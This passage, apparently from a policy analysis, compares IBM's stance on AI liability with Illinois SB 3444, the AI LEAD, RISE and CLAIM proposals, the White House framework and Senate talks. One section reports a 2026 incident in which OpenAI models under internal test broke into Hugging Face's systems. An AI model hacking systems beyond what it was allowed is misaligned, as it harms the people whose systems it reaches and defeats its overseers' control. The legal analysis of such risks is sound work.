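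In June 2023, Montgomery told the Senate that IBM did not believe Section 230's protections "should be ported into the realm of AI use-cases". She added that IBM supported broader reform of the law because Congress may not have fully considered the internet's present problems when it passed the law in 1996. She did not say in that answer whether IBM would also oppose a new shield with conditions attached.

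Krishna's essay leaves the same gap. His phrase "irrespective of reasonable care", which is also in IT-Online's version, echoes Hagemann's proposal. Krishna may have had the 2019 policy in mind, but he does not mention it.

A shield for companies that take reasonable care would change little in a negligence suit, which a careful developer should win anyway. It might shift the burden of proof, because Hagemann's wording suggests that the company would have to earn its exemption, whereas the injured person normally has to prove carelessness. The shield would affect product liability more, because it would excuse careful developers from strict liability for defective models. So a company could agree with all of Krishna's essay and still ask Congress to abolish strict liability for AI.

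### What other AI companies have supported

In 2023, Sam Altman called for a new liability framework, separate from Section 230, which seemed to be a bigger legal change than IBM wanted. A new framework can be stricter or more lenient than the common law, and by 2026 OpenAI was supporting a lenient one.

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. Cutinello, a reporter for The Daily Line, described it as an initiative of OpenAI. It would apply only to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It would also cover only "critical harm", which the bill defines as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause or materially enable the harm, either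 through someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer that had not caused such a catastrophe intentionally or recklessly would escape liability if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report summarising its tests. Developers with a similar protocol could qualify instead by accepting European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate their models.

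The bill would therefore protect some careless developers. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, which is much worse than failing to take a sensible precaution. Suppose a developer's protocol requires one week of testing for biological weapons risks when a sensible company would spend three months. The developer follows its protocol, publishes the results and releases a model that helps somebody make a weapon. The bill lists the subjects a protocol must cover but sets no minimum standard of testing, so the developer would owe nothing unless its conduct was reckless.

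The table compares the main options for a developer whose defective model caused the kind of catastrophe the bill covers. It assumes that the developer met any publication requirements and that the injured people can prove causation.

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
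| Strict liability with a reasonable-care shield | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| SB 3444 | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| A shield like Section 230 for AI output | Generally not liable | Generally not liable | Generally not liable |

Krishna's objection clearly applies to the last row. It also applies to SB 3444, because that bill would excuse a developer that had not taken reasonable care, but it applies less strongly there.

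OpenAI defended the bill in April 2026 as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). That overstates the bill's reach, since the bill would leave reckless developers liable and would not affect a suit like Garcia's, which concerned one death. But the harm it does cover is the worst that AI could do, and Fernandez was right that publishing documents is little to require in return for so much protection.

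Two law professors made similar criticisms to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the company's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The bill's supporters could reply that the threat of a huge judgment adds little deterrence because few developers could pay for a catastrophe, but that is a better argument for making developers buy insurance than for excusing them from liability.

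The bill stalled in the Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. That month, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* cited developments in Illinois as a sign that OpenAI was adjusting to a political mood more favourable to regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a different Illinois bill, which requires outside safety audits, before the legislature passed it in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. In August, OpenAI also asked California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

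OpenAI has therefore moved towards stricter safety rules, but a company can support audits and still want protection from lawsuits once it has passed them. OpenAI's April defence of SB 3444 remains the better evidence of its position on liability.

Anthropic has gone further than IBM on at least one kind of harm. It supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable when their models cause a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Montgomery thought the common law could handle most such questions without a new framework. SB 3261 would instead set liability by statute, so a bereaved parent would have less need to argue that an app is a product.

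Google and Meta have argued mostly about narrower questions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has been helping to draft state chatbot rules while pushing for loopholes. People hurt by a product exempt from a safety rule could not use a breach of that rule as evidence, but they could still sue for negligence, so an exemption is not a legal shield. Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict that it had harmed a young woman's mental health, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to its platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). That case concerns social media, and Meta would find the same argument much harder to make about text from its own AI models.

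Microsoft and IBM disagreed mainly about licensing in 2023. Politico reported that Krishna broke with Microsoft and other competitors when he warned against requiring a licence to develop AI. A company could consistently support both licensing and liability, because licensing controls who may build a model and liability determines who pays if it does harm.

### The case for a shield and the case against

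Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that Congress may stifle innovation if it does not extend Section 230 to AI. In comments reprinted in *Section 230*, a blog post, he predicts that uncertainty about liability will "haunt developers and investors". He worries most about small companies and open-source developers, who "could be decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate".

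Thierer is right that legal costs fall hardest on small companies. Defending a weak suit might cost $300,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice but could put a five-person company out of business. Daphne Keller of Stanford University told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that without Section 230, the largest online platforms could survive the added expense and uncertainty but "their smaller rivals could not", as LaCasse reports in *Section 230 at 30*.

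Uncertainty by itself is a weaker reason for a shield. Congress could end it for investors just as well by stating that Section 230 does not cover AI output. Thierer's argument about weak suits is better, but it supports measures aimed at those suits, such as making people who bring frivolous claims pay the other side's legal costs. A full shield would also block strong claims. SB 3444 would do little for the small developers he worries about, because few of them spend $100 million on computing for one model.

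John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, said it might be "a really good outcome" if liability for AI summaries encouraged search engines to keep sending people to the original sites. Publishers depend on those visits, and AI answers give readers less reason to click through. That outcome would help publishers, but people who find the summaries useful would lose something.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against a shield at the hearing where Keller spoke. He described two common explanations for what went wrong with Section 230. Some critics think Congress should never have protected platforms from claims over users' posts, because judges could have worked out fair rules case by case. Others blame a 1997 appeals court decision, Zeran v. America Online. Until then, a company that only distributed material could be liable if it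 knew the material was harmful and did nothing. The decision ended that rule for online services, so a platform could ignore a specific warning and keep its protection.

On either account, Carson argues, the shield stopped the law from developing. Courts had no occasion to decide how careful a platform should be, and Congress found the law almost impossible to change once the industry had grown. In 1996, only 7% of Americans had internet access, and Facebook didn't launch until eight years later. Carson thinks Congress can predict the future of AI no better than it could predict the internet's then, so it should not grant a protection that it may be unable to take back.

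This is a good argument against a permanent shield, and the chatbot suits support it. Judge Conway could decide that Character.AI was a product because no statute had already settled the question. But Carson gives little weight to what Section 230 made possible, including review sites and discussion forums that might not have survived lawsuits over their users' posts. That benefit is less relevant to AI, because a developer has far more control over what its model writes than a forum has over what its members post.

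Carson is open to some forms of protection. He suggests that Congress could require developers to carry liability insurance, let agencies set liability standards that change with the technology, and offer safe harbours to companies that pass an independent review. Such a safe harbour resembles IBM's 2019 proposal, except that an outside reviewer would judge the company's precautions before anyone was hurt. It would give small developers much of the certainty that Thierer wants, provided they could afford the review.

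Carson is most at odds with IBM over preemption. He argues that if Congress displaces state law on AI without replacing it with a real federal system, it in effect grants immunity, because injured people lose their state claims and get nothing in return. Montgomery opposed a Section 230 for AI and asked for federal preemption in the same set of answers. She also wanted federal rules that agencies would enforce, so IBM was not asking Congress to displace state law without replacing it. But Carson's objection would still apply if Congress displaced the states' common law along with their AI statutes, because agency enforcement does not compensate an injured person unless the law provides for it.

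## How the position compares with proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed versions of almost everything IBM asked for or opposed in 2023, but Congress has passed none of the liability proposals. The proposals can be compared with four parts of IBM's position: no blanket shield from liability for AI companies, liability based on a company's role, agency enforcement of new AI rules, and federal preemption of state law. IBM took these positions before nearly all of the proposals existed, so a bill that matches them may not have IBM's support.

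### Denying a shield

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023, the same month Montgomery answered the Senate's questions. Their bill would have stopped Section 230 from blocking civil claims or criminal charges over conduct involving an online service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

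This proposal is the closest to Krishna's essay. It creates no new duty, so an injured person would still have to win under existing law, and it does not deal with roles, agencies or preemption. Its weakness is that the word "involves" is too broad. A review site that used AI to fix the spelling in a diner's false review might lose its protection, even though the diner wrote the falsehood. Courts will probably reach the bill's result without the bill when a chatbot writes the text itself.

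### Creating liability

Senator Durbin had asked Montgomery whether AI needed a new liability framework. On 29 September 2025, he and Senator Hawley introduced a bill to create one, the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Hawley argues that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and that AI should be no different (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

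The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives four grounds for suing a developer:

- The developer designed the system carelessly. The injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- The developer carelessly failed to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise that the developer made about it.
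- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous at the time of sale or distribution. The developer is then liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

Lawyers would probably rely most on the last ground, strict liability, because the bill's requirement of an alternative design applies only to claims of careless design. The bill also treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, which addresses Arnold's worry that courts might excuse harm from a model's new abilities as unforeseeable.

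Krishna's essay is compatible with the bill, because the bill contains no liability shield. Montgomery's answers conflict with it, because she saw no need for a new framework and opposed private suits under new AI rules. The bill lets individuals and groups of individuals sue, as well as the federal and state attorneys general. It displaces state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give people stronger protection.

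The bill would place less liability on deployers than Krishna would. A deployer is liable in the same way as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and using a system as its developer intended never counts as either. In Krishna's example, an employer's hiring software marks down people over fifty. If the employer used the software as intended, a rejected applicant could sue the developer under the bill but generally not the employer. The employer would still have to answer for the discrimination, but only under existing discrimination law. The bill would add no liability for a deployer that was merely careless, for instance one that ignored months of suspicious results.

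Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* makes an exception when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer then has to pay in the developer's place and can try to recover the money afterwards. This protects the applicant when a small software company goes bankrupt. It also gives employers a reason to buy from developers that can pay their debts, which would favour large suppliers such as IBM.

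If both companies are at fault, the bill makes them jointly and severally liable, but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This limit seems to take away the injured person's right to collect the full amount from either company, which joint and several liability normally allows.

The bill would shift risk from IBM's customers to IBM. Banks and employers that used IBM's models as intended would mostly avoid liability, while IBM would face strict liability for defects and could not unreasonably limit that liability in its contracts. Durbin and Hawley list twelve endorsers, including the trial lawyers' association and one AI company, Bria AI. IBM is not on the list, but that does not mean it opposes the bill.

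Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included very similar liability rules in the Trump America AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft she released on 18 March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm described it two days later.

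Blackburn's draft differs from the AI LEAD Act in ways that bear on IBM's position. It adds a duty of care for chatbots and treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under the law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Montgomery wanted this kind of agency enforcement. The draft displaces some state AI laws but expressly preserves "a body of common law", so it would avoid the main danger in her request for preemption. It would repeal Section 230 after two years. IBM never asked for that, and its 2019 proposal would have let careful platforms keep the exemption.

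Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and would make it easier for third parties to sue the developer when an agent harms them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the draft with other plans.

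The draft is roughly what Krishna asked for on CNBC, if he meant his remark literally. It is much harder to reconcile with Montgomery's answers, because it would create a new basis for private suits. The argument for it is that a stranger whose computer an agent wrecks never chose to use the agent, and would struggle to prove carelessness because she cannot inspect the developer's tests. The drawback is that a developer that did everything right would still have to pay, and would probably raise its prices, buy insurance or keep some useful agents off the market.

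### When one company fills both roles

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described the incident as one focus of a Senate hearing that September. OpenAI had built the models and was also running them, so under Krishna's division between flaws and use, it could not have passed the blame to a customer. But the division does not settle whether OpenAI should pay only if it was careless.

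Existing hacking law does not settle it either. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a model acts on its own. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois shield bill, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. That is true of some criminal charges but not of the law in general, because a victim could still sue the developer for negligence.

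Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told the hearing that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and that state injury law and the FTC's powers could both hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Montgomery had argued much the same three years earlier. But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently did not think the common law was enough by itself.

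Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, propose to change the hacking statute instead. Hawley announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 29 September 2026, and they had introduced it by 1 October, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill sets separate tests for the two roles, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator, which Krishna calls a deployer, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability.

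The bill resembles Krishna's essay more than the other liability bills do. It distinguishes developers from deployers and bases liability on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. It would also suit the Hugging Face case, since Hugging Face would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. The AI LEAD Act would suit the case badly because its strict liability ground depends on a product's condition at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI was still testing these models. The Act also gives the right to sue to individuals and attorneys general, and Hugging Face is a company.

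The Hawley-Murphy bill's approach to enforcement fits IBM's position only in part. The bill relies on the federal and state attorneys general, but many states could bring similar suits, as they have against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The hacking statute already lets some victims sue, so extending it to developers would probably allow private suits too.

### Limiting liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in the RISE Act, S. 2081, which she introduced on 12 June 2025. The bill covers AI products that professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving clients. It makes a developer immune from civil liability for a product's errors if the developer publishes a model card and a model specification and tells professionals about the product's known limitations (U.S. Senate, 2025). The model card describes the product's training data, tests and intended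 uses. The developer must update both documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

Reasonable care requires more than disclosure. Suppose a developer sells doctors a tool that examines photographs of moles. It honestly publishes its test results, but it tested too few patients with dark skin to notice that the tool often misses their cancers. A sensible company would have tested more. A doctor relies on the tool, and a patient's cancer spreads. The developer was careless but probably not reckless, so under the bill it would owe the patient nothing. The bill therefore fails to meet the standard in Krishna's essay, because it would excuse a company that had not taken reasonable care.

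Lummis said in a statement to NBC News that licensed professionals "are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". The law on medicines offers a partial precedent. In most states a drug company can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who can weigh the risk for each patient. But warning doctors does not generally excuse a company that made a defective drug.

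The doctor may not be liable either, because relying on the tool may have been reasonable if its published results looked good and other doctors trusted it. The bill would displace the patient's state law claims against the developer, apart from claims such as fraud, and put nothing in their place. Carson warned about this outcome. Congress had not passed the bill by its intended start date, 1 December 2025.

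The White House published a framework for AI legislation in March 2026. According to The Fulcrum's summary, the White House recommended that Congress set one national standard, let states keep their laws protecting children, consumers and public safety, and rely on existing agencies such as the FTC. It also recommended that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits.

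The framework matches IBM's position on agencies and is close to it on preemption. Its rule on misuse is harder to reconcile with Krishna's essay. If the rule has no exception for carelessness, it would protect a developer from lawsuits even if the developer knew that criminals were using its model to write convincing scam letters to pensioners and could stop most of them with an inexpensive filter. A better rule would shield developers from liability only for misuse that reasonable precautions could not have prevented.

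By the autumn, administration officials were speaking more favorably about liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", a position close to Krishna's. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Krishna had also pointed to existing law when Axios asked him about federal rules in 2025.

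Bessent's remark and the March framework are compatible if developers are responsible for what their systems do on their own and users are responsible for misuse. That division is hard to apply because a developer's training and a user's instructions both shape what an agent does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

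### Federal standards

Other proposals focus on what developers must do before anyone gets hurt. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone and does not target AI. That makes the draft a safer form of preemption than Montgomery's broad phrase about state laws on "similar concerns". The draft would also be compatible with Trahan's later CLAIM draft, which covers who pays if something goes wrong.

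In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a stronger bill. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon.

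Much of this is close to what Montgomery asked for. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not published a text by 14 September, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

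The power to block a release comes close to the licensing that Krishna opposes. A licence would require a developer to wait for government approval, while the Senate plan would let it release a model unless the government objected, and a court could overrule the objection. In practice, the difference depends on how long the government could delay a release. If officials had two weeks to object, the plan would resemble the short security reviews that Krishna accepted in May 2026. If they could keep asking for more tests, developers would in effect need permission. IBM would have less at stake than Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters named as having the most advanced models.

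None of the proposals with reasonably clear terms on all four points matches IBM's 2023 position completely:

| Proposal | Shield for careless developers | Who is responsible | Who enforces it | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in 2023 | No broad shield | Developers for flaws, deployers for use | Agencies for new rules, courts for existing law | Preemption of "similar" laws |
| AI LEAD Act | None | Mainly developers | Attorneys general and injured people | Displaced only where it conflicts |
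| Blackburn draft | None | Mainly developers | Injured people, with FTC law for chatbot duties | Common law kept, some AI laws displaced |
| RISE Act | Yes, in return for disclosure | The professional using the AI | Courts | Claims against immune developers displaced |
| White House framework | Yes, for misuse by others | The person misusing the AI | Existing agencies | One national standard, with exceptions |
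| Senate talks | None reported | Developers of the most advanced models | Commerce Department | Laws on certain catastrophic risks displaced |

The Senate talks come closest to IBM's position, except for the power to block releases. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had reached a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

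Some bills in Congress would test or switch off dangerous models without deciding who pays for harm. Hawley and Blumenthal want a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, and in September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, linked that bill to the OpenAI incident. Such bills could still affect lawsuits, because a developer that ignored an official warning would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

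### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 (Bracy, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). They plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres when they take control in January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will each need a new lead sponsor. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and will be in the majority, which improves the prospects of her CLAIM draft.

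Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The morning after the election, he wrote that Democrats might have 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would still be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. President Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

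Democrats will therefore need Republican votes, and they are more likely to get them on liability than on many other AI questions. Hawley has sponsored three bills to make AI companies easier to sue, each with a Democrat. Trump is a harder obstacle, because in mid-September he said existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Supporters of a liability bill could quote Bessent to him, but Bessent was defending existing law, and both the AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM draft would add to it.
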